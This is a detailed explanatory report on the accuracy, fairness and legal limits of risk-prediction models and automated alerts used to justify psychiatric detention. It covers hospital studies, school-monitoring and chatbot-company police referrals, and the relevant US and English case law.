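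Calibration is the match between the probabilities a model gives and what then happens. If a model gives 200 patients a 10% risk, about 20 of them should have the event. Virginia's checklist was poorly calibrated, since its original risk estimates turned out to be far too high. A badly calibrated model may still rank patients in the right order, but its percentages will mislead any doctor or tribunal that reads them. (Whether even a correct percentage can meet the standard of proof is a legal question.)

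The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who will have the event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who will not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The AUC combines performance across every possible threshold and does not reflect how rare the event is, so a hospital cannot use it to work out how many people it would wrongly flag at its chosen threshold. Buyers will still see this figure more often than any other. *Machine learning for violence prediction*, a systematic review of 40 models, found that most studies reported little besides the AUC and only about a fifth reported calibration.

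### Suicide and self-harm

Current suicide models perform roughly like the one in the example. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed groups of patients over time, the suicide models had a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 45%, so they missed more than half of the people who died. About 6% of the people they flagged died by suicide. For self-harm that led to hospital treatment, 17% of flags were correct.

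Some of the studies compared selected people who had harmed themselves with selected people who had not, a design that makes prediction look more accurate. The two groups are often the same size, so self-harm looks far more common than it is. In such studies of self-harm, the pooled AUC was 0.93 and the sensitivity 82%, compared with 0.80 and 46% in studies that followed whole groups. An overseer should ask for results from studies that followed whole groups, but treat even these with care, because Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to have a low risk of bias.

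They also calculated how a model with a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the pooled results, would perform in different populations over one year.

| Population and event | People who have the event | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| General population, suicide | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| After discharge from psychiatric hospital, suicide | 0.5% | 5% |
| After hospital treatment for self-harm, suicide | 2% | 17% |
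| After discharge from psychiatric hospital, self-harm | 6.5% | 41% |
| After hospital treatment for self-harm, further self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The last row is less promising for emergency holds, because a doctor deciding on one wants to know about the next few days, when far fewer people will have the event than over a whole year. After discharge from a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year but only 2.1% within four weeks. Even with a likelihood ratio of 20, a model predicting self-harm over those four weeks would be right about only 30% of the patients it flagged.

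A few individual models do better. According to the same review, 60% of the flags from a model for US veterans of the Gulf War were right, though it found only 27% of the veterans who went on to harm themselves. Raising the threshold for a flag usually makes flags more reliable but causes the system to miss more people.

The best argument for these models is that they can identify a small group of patients in whom much of the risk is concentrated. In one study that the review cites, the 5% of mental health patients with the highest scores accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. A simulation found that active contact and follow-up could be cost-effective even if the model that selected patients had a sensitivity of only 17%, provided its specificity was 95%. This is a reasonable case for phoning the patients a model selects, since a false positive leads to an unnecessary call.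 A false positive that leads to detention deprives someone of their liberty and possibly their job, so the same model could be far too inaccurate for that use.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate either to screen patients or to choose who gets intensive care, and that they do no better than older risk questionnaires. Poor accuracy had already led guideline writers in several countries to advise against allocating aftercare by risk category. In England, the NHS's clinical guidance body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), recommends a psychosocial assessment after self-harm, in which a mental health professional works out with the patient why they harmed themselves, assesses what they need and makes sure they are offered that care. Spittal and colleagues see no reason in the machine-learning results to change this advice. The advice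 covers care after self-harm, not detention, but a hospital that should not use a risk score to decide who gets therapy would find it hard to defend using one to decide whom to detain.

### Predicting detention in Denmark

In *Predicting involuntary admission following inpatient psychiatric treatment using machine learning*, Perfalk, Damgaard and colleagues (2024) used a model to estimate the chance that a voluntary patient discharged from a psychiatric hospital in the Central Denmark Region would return involuntarily within 180 days. They used 50,364 discharges of 17,968 patients and gave the model 1,828 pieces of information about each discharge, including diagnoses, medication, past coercion and words from the clinical notes. They left out anyone with an involuntary admission in the previous two years, because clinicians would already know about that risk.

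On patients it had not seen before, the model had an AUC of 0.84. When it flagged the 5% of discharges with the highest scores, it found 39% of those that preceded an involuntary admission, and 36% of its flags were right. When it flagged only 1%, about half the flags were right, but it found only 12% of the cases. When it flagged half of all discharges, it found 90% of the cases, and 8% of the flags were right. The right threshold depends on what staff will do with a flag, so a hospital should decide that first.

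The researchers want to use the model to prevent detention by offering flagged patients a crisis plan or closer outpatient care. Among correctly flagged patients, the median time from first flag to admission was 70 days, long enough to arrange such help. At the 5% setting, 192 of the 301 flags in the test were wrong. If each led to a crisis plan, some patients would have unnecessary appointments. The study did not test whether the help would work. All the patients came from one region, so another hospital could not assume it would get the same results.

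### When a model moves to another hospital

A Dutch study shows how much accuracy a model can lose when it is used at another hospital fairly nearby. In *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment*, Menger, Spruit and colleagues (2019) built one model at an academic hospital in Utrecht and another at a general psychiatric hospital in the Rotterdam area. Both models used psychiatrists' and nurses' notes up to the end of a patient's first day to predict violence or threats over the rest of the first four weeks. The researchers then tested each model at the other hospital.

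| Where they tested it | Where they built it | AUC | Violent admissions found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht | Utrecht | 0.797 | 33% | 34% |
| Utrecht | Rotterdam | 0.722 | 25% | 25% |
| Rotterdam | Rotterdam | 0.764 | 34% | 34% |
| Rotterdam | Utrecht | 0.643 | 13% | 13% |

Specificity barely changed and stayed above 92%, so a hospital that monitored only specificity would not have noticed the problem. Differences in local vocabulary may partly explain it. "Aggressive" was linked to violence at both sites, but the other linked words differed, such as "colleague" and "door" in Utrecht and "staff" and "office" in Rotterdam. Rotterdam's patients were also 12 years older on average and more often had a substance-related disorder.

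More training data does not necessarily solve this. The Mental Health Research Network, a US research group, built suicide-attempt models from about 20 million visits at seven health systems and published them for others to use. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026) tested the models on more than 750,000 visits at an eighth system, UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts. In primary care, the published model had an AUC of 0.67 and a sensitivity of 25%. In mental health clinics, where a hospital would most want it to work, its AUC was 0.65 and its sensitivity was 3%.

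The researchers got much better results when they trained new models on their own system's data. In the mental health clinics, 99% of one model's flags were correct, far above anything in the pooled research. The way the researchers divided the data may explain this, because they appear to have assigned visits, rather than patients, to the training and test sets. If a patient visited a clinic four times before a suicide attempt, the model could have been trained on three of those visits and tested on the fourth. The Danish and Dutch teams kept all of a patient's records in the same set. An overseer should ask any developer which method they used.

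Only three of the 38 studies in the systematic review of violence prediction tested a model at a second site. Watts, de Azevedo Cardoso and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting criminal and violent outcomes in psychiatry*, pooled nine studies and found an AUC of 0.816, with sensitivity and specificity both at about 73%. On a ward like Utrecht's, where 9% of admissions involved violence, only about one in five of the admissions flagged by such a model would involve violence.

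A hospital can find out how a model performs on its own patients by running it for some months without showing staff the scores, then comparing the scores with what happened. But the test may include too few events to measure the model's sensitivity precisely. In the example of 10,000 patients, only 50 have the event, and if the model finds 30 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 46% to 72%. A small hospital may need to pool its test with others or accept that it cannot measure sensitivity well enough to justify using the model for detention. Test results also go out of date. In Denmark, the models gradually became less accurate in the years after training.

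### Errors that fall more heavily on some groups

A model with an acceptable average error rate can still have a high error rate for some patients. *Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care* reports a test of this at a large psychiatric hospital in Toronto. The researchers trained a model to predict aggressive incidents using the health records of 17,703 patients, covering 42,719 days of observation between January 2016 and May 2022. The best version had an AUC of 0.812. They then calculated how often it predicted an incident when none followed, for different groups of patients. The rates are in the study's *Supplementary methods*.

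| Characteristic | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | Middle Eastern 8.0%, Black 6.9%, Indigenous 5.5%, mixed 5.3%, White 4.0%, South Asian 3.6%, Asian 3.2%, Latin American 3.1% |
| Gender | Men 5.4%, women 4.3%, gender expansive 4.2% |
| Arrival | Police 9.4%, mobile crisis team 4.8%, alone 3.3%, case worker or nurse 3.0%, friend or family 2.6%, other 5.5% |
| Housing | Unstable or none 8.3%, supportive 5.0%, own home 3.3%, rented 3.2%, with family 2.7% |
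| Citizenship | Canadian 4.3%, not Canadian 2.1% |

Middle Eastern men had the highest rate of any combination of race and gender, at 9.3%, compared with 4.4% for White men. But only 37 Middle Eastern patients in the whole sample had an incident, so their figures are less certain than those for Black or White patients.

Any model that works would produce part of this pattern. Of the patients who came with the police, 8% had an incident, compared with under 2% of those who came alone. If a score of 40% means a 40% chance of aggression in both groups, a larger share of the police arrivals will score above the threshold, including a larger share of those who turn out to be peaceful. To equalise the false positive rates, the hospital would have to use a different threshold for each group, so a score that flagged a patient who came alone might not flag one who came with the police. *Ethical trade-offs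 in AI for mental health* describes the general problem that a system cannot mathematically satisfy all the plausible definitions of fairness at once. The debate began with COMPAS, a risk tool in US criminal courts that wrongly flagged Black defendants about twice as often as White ones.

Different rates of aggression do not fully explain the result for Black patients, however. The model detected a slightly smaller share of real incidents among Black patients than among White patients (28% against 31%), yet produced many more false positives. If it had only flagged Black patients more readily, it would have detected more of the incidents among them. Its AUC was also lower for Black patients, at 0.78 compared with 0.82. The model was worse at distinguishing which Black patients would become aggressive, and changing the threshold would not fix that.

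Staff ratings had similar problems. Psychiatric News (2024) reported on a study of 7,424 patients at the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health in Toronto, in which 76% of staff ratings of violence risk matched what happened. The ratings were less accurate for Black patients, for those who arrived with the police and for those in supportive or unstable housing. This partly defends the model, since the realistic alternative may be staff judgement that is also biased. But staff ratings also seem to have been among the model's inputs, and staff decide which incidents to record. A model with such inputs can pass staff errors on to the next doctor in a score that looks independent of staff judgement.

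A false positive on a ward is also harder to interpret than one in an outpatient clinic. Staff who expect violence may isolate or sedate the patient. *Doubt or punish*, a study by Carboni, Wehrens and colleagues of a violence-prediction pilot at two Dutch clinics, mentions both responses. If no incident follows, the prediction is recorded as wrong, whether staff prevented an attack or sedated someone who was never going to attack anyone. The Toronto rates cannot separate these cases. To do so, an overseer would need to know what staff did to each patient and whether they did it more often to some groups.

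If a language model drafts an assessment without giving a score, testers can't calculate these rates directly. They can instead submit the same invented case many times, changing only the patient's race, housing or manner of arrival, and count how often the recommendation changes from discharge to detention.

### Whether detention would prevent the harm

Even a perfect prediction of whether the event will happen would not show that detention would prevent it. Detention keeps people away from dangerous situations and may get them treatment, but it can also cause them to lose a job, a home or their trust in doctors. These benefits and harms are hard to weigh from hospital records because doctors detain the patients who worry them most. If those patients later do badly, it may be because of the detention or because they were more ill to begin with.

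*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) avoids this problem by using differences between physicians in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. An emergency physician there can detain a patient for up to five days without a judge's approval. A physician who finishes one case takes the most urgent patient waiting, so chance largely determines whether a patient gets a strict or a lenient physician. The most lenient detained 11% of the patients they evaluated, while 46 physicians detained every one.

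The researchers studied 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65, conducted by 424 physicians at 14 hospitals from June 2014 to the end of 2023. They compared patients who came to the same hospital at similar times and could have seen any of several physicians. The patients' recorded characteristics had no significant relation to how strict their physician was, as one would expect if patients had been assigned to physicians at random. If patients who happened to see strict physicians did worse afterwards, detention was the likely reason.

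This method measures the effect of detention only on patients whom some physicians would detain and others would release, about 43% of the sample. Of every 1,000 such patients who were released, about 33 were charged with a violent crime within three months and 11 died by suicide or overdose. Detention raised these numbers by about 26 and 10, nearly doubling both. A simple comparison of all detained and released patients had shown no significant difference in either outcome.

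Detention also reduced employment and earnings, and increased homeless shelter use among people who had not used a shelter in the previous year. The researchers think this disruption may explain the harm. They found no evidence that detention led to better follow-up care, or that patients overdosed because they had lost their tolerance for drugs while in hospital.

These are preliminary results from one county, and they have several limits:

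- They do not apply to patients whom every physician would detain, who may well benefit.
- The county detains a high proportion of the people it evaluates, 78%. Two years before the study period, a man had shot several people at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital, which probably made physicians more cautious. In a place that detains only the most severely ill, the borderline patients would be different and the effect might be too.
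- A criminal charge is an imperfect measure of violence. Among patients whom the police had referred, detention had no effect on violent charges.
- The method assumes that strict physicians affect their patients only by detaining them. The researchers cannot test this directly, although different doctors treat the patients once they are on a ward.

Even so, the study covers the patients who matter most for judging a risk score. A score is most likely to change the decision when doctors disagree about whether to detain a patient, and in Allegheny County detention harmed these patients on average. A score that led doctors there to detain more of them could have increased deaths, even if it accurately predicted who was in danger. Before a hospital uses a score to support detention, it therefore needs evidence that patients fare better when doctors use it, ideally from a trial in which some sites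 have the score and others do not.

### Past detention as a label

Developers train a model on past cases, each with an answer attached, called a label. In the Danish study, the label was whether the patient had an involuntary admission. This suited the study because the researchers wanted to know which patients would be detained if nobody offered help first. The same label would be a poor one for a model that advises doctors whom to detain, because it records what earlier doctors did, whether or not they were right.

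The Danish results show how strongly such a model relies on past decisions. When the researchers added back patients with a recent involuntary admission, the AUC in the training data rose from 0.79 to 0.91. The word "police" in the notes was among the most useful predictors in the main model. Both findings may reflect severe illness, as the researchers suggest for "police", but they may also reflect that officers and doctors are quicker to detain patients they already know. If a hospital used the model to decide on detention, each new detention would raise the patient's score the next time.

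The label can be arbitrary. In Allegheny County, about 43% of patients would be recorded as detained or released depending on which physician was on shift. A model trained on those records would learn the habits of the average physician there, and a developer who tested it against similar records would report that it was accurate. The model's predictions would also reflect earlier decisions about whom to bring in for evaluation. Black residents made up 13.5% of the county's population but 28% of the evaluations.

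Actual harm, such as a suicide attempt or an assault, is a better label, but detention or treatment can prevent the harm that the model is meant to predict. If doctors prevent a woman's suicide by detaining her, her record contains no suicide, and a model trained on such records could classify patients with her symptoms as safe. Developers can reduce this problem by recording each patient's treatment and adjusting for it, but they can rarely eliminate it.

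An overseer can check the label without knowing machine learning by drawing a random sample of the past cases, hiding the original decisions and asking two independent clinicians whether each patient needed detention. If the clinicians often disagree with each other or with those decisions, high accuracy mainly means that the model imitates past decisions well.

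## Responding to automated alerts from outside hospital

Hospital risk models mostly score patients whom clinicians already know. An alert from outside the hospital may concern someone who has never seen a psychiatrist, and a police officer is often the first to act on it. Schools, social networks and chatbot companies now generate such alerts from what people type, and some of the alerts have led to an arrest on the same day.

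### From a message to a hold

Suppose the alert about the man with schizophrenia had come from a chatbot company instead of his sister. Late one evening he tells the chatbot that his neighbours are poisoning him and that he will stop them tonight. Software flags the message. Within an hour, a company employee reads the conversation, thinks the threat is credible and contacts the police. A dispatcher sends two officers, and by 2 a.m. they have taken him to hospital on an emergency hold. Nobody involved has met him before, and only the employee has read the whole conversation.

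| Handover | Who can stop it | What that person may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Software to company reviewer | The reviewer, by dismissing the flag | Who was typing, and whether they meant it |
| Reviewer to school, relative or police | Whoever receives the report, by checking it and closing the case | The rest of the conversation |
| Dispatcher to officers | The dispatcher, by phoning first or sending a crisis team | Anything the company left out |
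| Officers to hospital | The officers, by leaving or arranging voluntary help | The person's medical history |
| Emergency hold to longer detention | The examining clinician, by releasing the person | What the person originally wrote |

Five people could have stopped the process, but for each of them, passing the case on was safer than closing it. A reviewer who dismisses a flag may be blamed if somebody dies, but can avoid that risk by forwarding it and leaving the decision to the police. The officers may then assume that the company had good reason to call.

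Some alerts pass through fewer people. In *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation, Lurye (2025) reports that school-monitoring software can immediately notify school officials and the police. In one case from the investigation, Snapchat's software detected a girl's joke about school shootings, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours.

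### School-monitoring alerts

Thousands of US school districts use programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert, which scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm or violence. The best-known figures on what happens after an alert come from two districts.

Lurye reports that Gaggle sent almost 500 alerts in four years to school safety staff in Polk County, Florida, a district with over 100,000 students. The alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations under the Baker Act, the state's law on emergency psychiatric examination. That is about one for every seven alerts. Officers gave the figures at public school board meetings.

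In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle sent the school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 false alarms about homework. Lurye obtained these figures through a public records request.

Polk County counted fewer alerts in four years than Lawrence did in ten months, so the two districts probably counted different things. Polk's 500 alerts may include only those that somebody had already considered serious, rather than everything the software flagged. It would be a mistake to apply Lawrence's false-alarm rate to them.

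Neither set of figures shows how many holds were justified. To judge that, an overseer would need to know what each child wrote, what the officer found and what the examining clinician concluded. A quick release would not prove that the officer was wrong to act, since the officer had less information than the clinician. The Polk figures also do not show how many of the 72 children would have been noticed anyway, or what happened to them afterwards. Several alerts may concern the same child, and alert counts omit students who were in danger but wrote nothing that the software picked up.

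The Lawrence figures have a different weakness. The school's own staff decided which alerts counted as non-issues. The remaining third were not necessarily emergencies. School officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Even if all of these came in the same ten months, they were probably less than a tenth of the alerts.

Companies disclose little about their false-alarm rates, so a district has to collect its own data. It also has to preserve the evidence. When Gaggle flagged pictures from a Lawrence photography class for nudity, it automatically deleted them from the students' accounts, and the students could show that the alarm was false only because some had kept copies.

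#### The case for monitoring

The companies and schools have a serious argument for monitoring students' writing. Lightspeed's chief of staff, Amy Bennett, says the software helps understaffed schools notice bullying, abuse and self-harm early. Anne Costello, a Lawrence school board member, defended Gaggle as a trade-off "for the greater good". If an alert leads a counsellor to talk privately with a student who turns out to be fine, it does little harm. However, a student who learns that the school reads everything may stop writing honestly.

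An alert can do much more harm when it leads to the police. In August 2023, classmates of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. She replied with a joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her that same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day.

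Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment". This is a fair point about the software's purpose, but Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Once staff classed the joke as a threat, they could not choose to handle it themselves. If a district in a state with such a law buys early-warning software, it must report to the police any alert that staff class as a threat of mass violence, whatever the developer intended.

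Hospitalization can also do harm. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told the Associated Press that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. The 72 holds in Polk County may have saved some lives and frightened other children away from asking for help again, but nobody has published a follow-up that would show which effect was larger.

### What chatbot companies do

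The argument for some kind of alert is perhaps strongest for chatbots, because a person may mention suicide only to a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a young woman who had used an older version of ChatGPT as a therapist before she died by suicide in 2024. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that it trains the current version to recognise warning signs and direct people to crisis services.

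Police referral is a poor general response to automated alerts because so many people could be flagged. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports an estimate that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. If OpenAI reported 1% of them, police forces around the world would receive more than 10,000 reports a week, and most would probably be false positives because suicide attempts are rare.

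OpenAI treats suicide and violence differently.

| Situation | Who reviews it | Who may be told |
|---|---|---|
| Adult at risk of suicide, with a trusted contact | Trained reviewers | The contact, without any chat details |
| Adult at risk of suicide, without one | No review for a trusted-contact notice | Normally nobody; the user sees crisis helplines |
| Teenager at risk of self-harm, on an account linked to a parent's | Trained reviewers | The parent, without a transcript |
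| User who may harm others | Trained reviewers, then a deeper investigation | The police, if the risk is imminent and credible |

#### Threats to other people

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company decides whether to notify the police about a user. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and a trained employee reads it in context and can dismiss the flag. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, the company investigates further and assesses the risk against structured criteria. It notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and mental health experts help with difficult cases.

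OpenAI loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police after failing to report one who later carried out a mass shooting. In June 2025, its software flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, and a reviewer considered whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it because it saw no credible and imminent planning. Eight months later, Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Canadian police (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

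O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company makes a report. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. That is reassuring about this case, but it is easy to write a rule that catches a person whose crime is already known. It is harder to know how many harmless people officers would visit under the same rule, and O'Leary gave no estimate.

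*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, proposes a legal duty to report clear threats and an independent panel of experts to review borderline ones. The panel is the better idea because its members would have less reason than a company to protect themselves by reporting everything, but it would need to work within hours. A duty to report could produce more cases like the one in Tennessee unless the law defined a threat narrowly.

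Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also reports some users. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the arrest of a Florida woman who allegedly wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office, and the next day that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, monitoring software passed the messages to a human review team, which told the police. Deputies detained her at home without incident, and prosecutors charged her with a felony. According to the sheriff, she later said that she uses AI like a diary. A reviewer could not have told from the text alone whether that was true, though the police could check whether she had a new gun.

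#### Suicide and trusted contacts

OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Its 2026 account of police referrals likewise mentions only harm to others. But the company can change this policy, and it already has exceptions. OpenAI (2026) allows the company to give user data to a government in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury to "a person", which could include the user. For teenagers, OpenAI said in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it was working out when to call emergency services if it could not reach a parent.

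For adults, the main alternative to the police is the trusted contact, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in May. A user names one adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious concern about suicide, the user first gets a message saying that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggesting ways to start a conversation with them. A trained reviewer then reads the exchange, and OpenAI aims to finish this review within an hour. If the reviewer agrees, the contact gets a short notice asking them to check in on the user.

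This design has two advantages over a call to the police. The user chooses in advance who will hear about a crisis, and learns beforehand that a notification may go out. By contrast, the man in the earlier example would find out about the alert when officers knocked on his door.

ChatGPT's notice tells the trusted contact that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way, but deliberately omits what they wrote. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* warns that the notice may not reflect how the person feels and that the feature is not an emergency service. A frightened contact may still call the police straight away. The dispatcher would then have a second-hand report with no quoted words, no known method and perhaps no location, so the contact should try to reach the person first.

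Few people may have set the feature up. In September 2026, NPR found that neither its reporter nor several other ChatGPT users had ever received a prompt about it, and that the voice version did not support it. OpenAI said adoption was good but gave no numbers. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, said that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, which may make them reluctant to name a contact. Members of peer support groups were more positive and told researchers they would like to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly.

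Parents of teenagers with linked ChatGPT accounts can receive alerts about self-harm and possible eating disorders after a human review. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* adds that parents may also be notified if the company closes the teenager's account over violent conversations, though the review process may differ. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms but argues that alerting a parent is better than staying silent. That is reasonable for most families, but an alert may leave a teenager worse off if their distress is about a violent parent.

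Claude's software displays a banner with helplines when it detects a possible risk of suicide, according to Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users*. Anthropic's privacy policy permits disclosure to the police to prevent serious harm "to any person", so it does not rule out a report about someone who threatens only themselves.

heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* criticized the police referrals, asking which police force OpenAI would contact and how it would know where a user was. Locating users raises privacy concerns, and officers sent to an old address may frighten a stranger and miss the person in danger. Futurism contrasted the referrals with a call by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for ChatGPT conversations to have the same kind of privacy as those with a therapist or lawyer.

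### What police need before they enter or detain

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches and seizures by the government, but generally not a private company's scanning of its own service. For a chatbot alert, it therefore usually starts to apply when the police act. Police need separate justifications for entering a home and for seizing the person inside.

#### Entering a home

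In *Case v. Montana* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed the test for when police may enter a home without a warrant in an emergency. William Case had told his former girlfriend by phone that he was going to kill himself. She heard a click like the cocking of a gun, then a pop, then nothing, and called the police. The officers knew he had threatened suicide before. Through the windows they saw an empty holster and what looked like a suicide note, and he did not answer when they shouted. About 40 minutes after arriving, they went in. Case came out of a closet holding what looked like a gun, and an officer shot and wounded him.

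Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous court, held that the entry was lawful. Police may enter if they have "an objectively reasonable basis for believing" that someone inside is seriously injured or faces an imminent threat of serious injury. Kagan rejected the Montana court's test, which resembled reasonable suspicion, the standard for briefly stopping someone in the street. She also rejected Case's argument for requiring probable cause, the usual standard for a criminal search, because it belongs to the investigation of crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds Warrantless Entry in Emergency Aid Case* cites an earlier decision that officers do not need "ironclad proof" of a serious injury. Once inside, they may search only as far as the emergency and their own safety require.

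The court did not consider an automated alert, but the officers had much more evidence than a worrying phone call. A company's report that a user "expressed suicidal intent" would lack the gunshot, the history, the note and the silence, and on its own would probably not justify forcing a door. A report that quoted a user saying he had just taken an overdose at a known address would be far stronger, especially if he then failed to answer the phone.

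#### Unverified tips

Two older Supreme Court decisions help with judging such reports, although both concern suspected crime. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. The court held that the tip did not justify stopping and searching him, because the caller had described his appearance correctly but had not shown any knowledge of the gun. It left open whether a tip about a greater danger, such as a bomb, would need less support. In *Navarette v. California* (2014), the court allowed police to stop a truck after a caller reported that it had just run her off the road. She had apparently seen this herself and reported it promptly on a traceable emergency line.

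A chatbot company that sends an alert is a better source than an anonymous caller because it is identifiable and has an exact record of the words. But the record proves only that somebody typed them on that account. It doesn't show whether they were a plan, a joke or part of a story, or whether the account holder wrote them. Officers therefore also need evidence about the person's situation.

#### Seizing the person

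Lower federal courts have generally required police to have probable cause to believe that a person is dangerous to themselves or others before seizing them for a psychiatric examination. State law adds its own conditions. In *Bailey v. Kennedy* (2003), a neighbour had reported that a man was suicidal. The man told the officers that he was not and asked them to leave, but they forced him to the ground and took him for an evaluation. A federal appeals court held that the report and what the officers saw at the house did not amount to probable cause.

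*Corrigan v. District of Columbia* (2016) involved a situation closer to a chatbot alert, because the report came from a crisis hotline that the man himself had called. He came out of his home to meet the police and denied that he intended to harm himself, but officers then broke into the home and searched it. A federal appeals court held the search unlawful.

*Case* leaves some doubt about the standard for seizing a person. Police could use its reasoning that probable cause belongs to criminal investigation to argue for a looser test in psychiatric cases. But the decision was about entry, and Justice Gorsuch wrote in a separate opinion that the common law would demand "a good deal more" to justify a serious loss of liberty than to excuse entering a property to save a life. Until a court rules otherwise, officers should assume they still need probable cause for the hold, even when they entered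 the home lawfully.

### A procedure for whoever receives the alert

The receiver may be a school official, a dispatcher or a crisis worker. If the alert suggests that someone is injured or that an attempt is under way, the receiver should send an ambulance immediately and make the checks while it is on its way. In other cases, following this order gives the best chance of catching a mistake before it leads to a hold.

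1. Verify the alert. Ask the sender for the exact words and the surrounding conversation, the time of the message, and how they identified the writer and the address. Find out whether a person reviewed it, and whether it could be homework, fiction or a shared account. A sender who refuses to provide the words has given the receiver very little to act on.
2. Contact the person. A phone call may show within minutes that they are safe, or that they need help and will accept it. If they do not answer, try a relative or friend who can describe how they have been. With a child, this normally means a parent, unless the message suggests that the parent is the danger.
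3. Send a clinician in preference to the police. A mobile crisis team can assess someone at home and arrange voluntary care. Police may have to attend if there is a weapon or a threat to others, ideally with a mental health professional. They should know which parts of the alert nobody has confirmed.
4. Record the reason for any escalation. Write down the facts that made the next step necessary, what gentler option the receiver tried or rejected, and who decided. "The system flagged him as high risk" is not an adequate reason, because the examining clinician cannot test it.

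Good evidence supports the preference for clinicians. Justice Sotomayor, in her separate opinion in *Case*, cites research finding that people with serious mental health conditions are seven times more likely than the general population to be killed in police encounters. She also cites a count of 178 cases over two years in which officers shot dead the people they had been called to help. Her suggestions include talking from a distance or by phone, asking family to help, and calling in trained negotiators. She argues that entry may itself be unreasonable if the main danger would come from the officers' arrival.

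The receiver should keep the same record for alerts they close, and add what happened to the person afterwards. If Polk County had kept these records for all its nearly 500 alerts, its school board could have asked independent clinicians to review the 72 holds alongside a sample of the cases that ended without a hold.

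## Finding out whom the law requires to examine and decide

After an alert brings someone to hospital, detention law usually specifies who must examine them and decide whether they stay. Legislators wrote many of these rules long before hospitals used risk scores, partly to stop doctors from detaining people on someone else's word. The rules restrict software more directly than the newer statutes on AI, so anyone checking whether a system is lawful should read them first.

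### Physical attendance in England and Wales

Under the Mental Health Act 1983, both doctors who recommend detention must have "personally examined" the patient. Whoever applies for the detention must have "personally seen" the patient in the previous 14 days. During the coronavirus pandemic, NHS England issued guidance that allowed staff to do both by video. Devon Partnership NHS Trust asked the High Court to confirm that this was lawful, and the government supported the trust. Two judges refused in January 2021, holding that both phrases require physical attendance, according to ICLR's law report *Regina (Devon Partnership NHS Trust) v Secretary of State for Health* (2021).

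Most of their reasons apply to software as well as to video. In England, judges normally hold the power to take away a person's liberty. Where a statute gives that power to somebody else, the courts read its conditions "particularly strictly". The Act also requires a medical examination, which involves more than conversation. A psychiatrist may need to notice shaking, scars from self-harm or the smell of alcohol, or to take the patient's temperature in case a physical illness explains the symptoms.

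The judges also relied on history. Some Victorian doctors had signed blank certificates of insanity for asylum owners to fill in. In *Hall v Semple* (1862), a doctor admitted that his only evidence for certifying a man was what the man's wife had told him. Parliament responded by requiring the doctor who makes the recommendation to examine the patient.

The trust wanted doctors to decide for themselves when video was good enough. The judges replied that a doctor who cannot perceive certain signs may wrongly conclude that they do not matter. A doctor who reads only a program's summary of an interview has the same problem, because the summary does not show what the program left out.

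The barrister the court had asked to put the opposing case warned that hospitals short of money might contract assessments out to doctors abroad. Hospitals would be even more tempted to use software, which costs less than a doctor. The BMJ (2021) reported that the judges acknowledged the difficulties their ruling would cause but left any change to Parliament. In *Court's ruling on remote MHA assessments* (2021), NHS England told hospitals to stop remote assessments for detention and to reassess in person, as soon as possible, anyone still detained after a remote assessment.

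### Renewals

The Devon ruling did not cover renewals, for which the Act requires the responsible clinician to "examine" the patient, without the word "personally". In *Derbyshire Health Care NHS Trust v Secretary of State for Health* (2023), the trust argued that video could be enough for renewals because this clinician already knows the patient, but Mr Justice Lane disagreed in the High Court.

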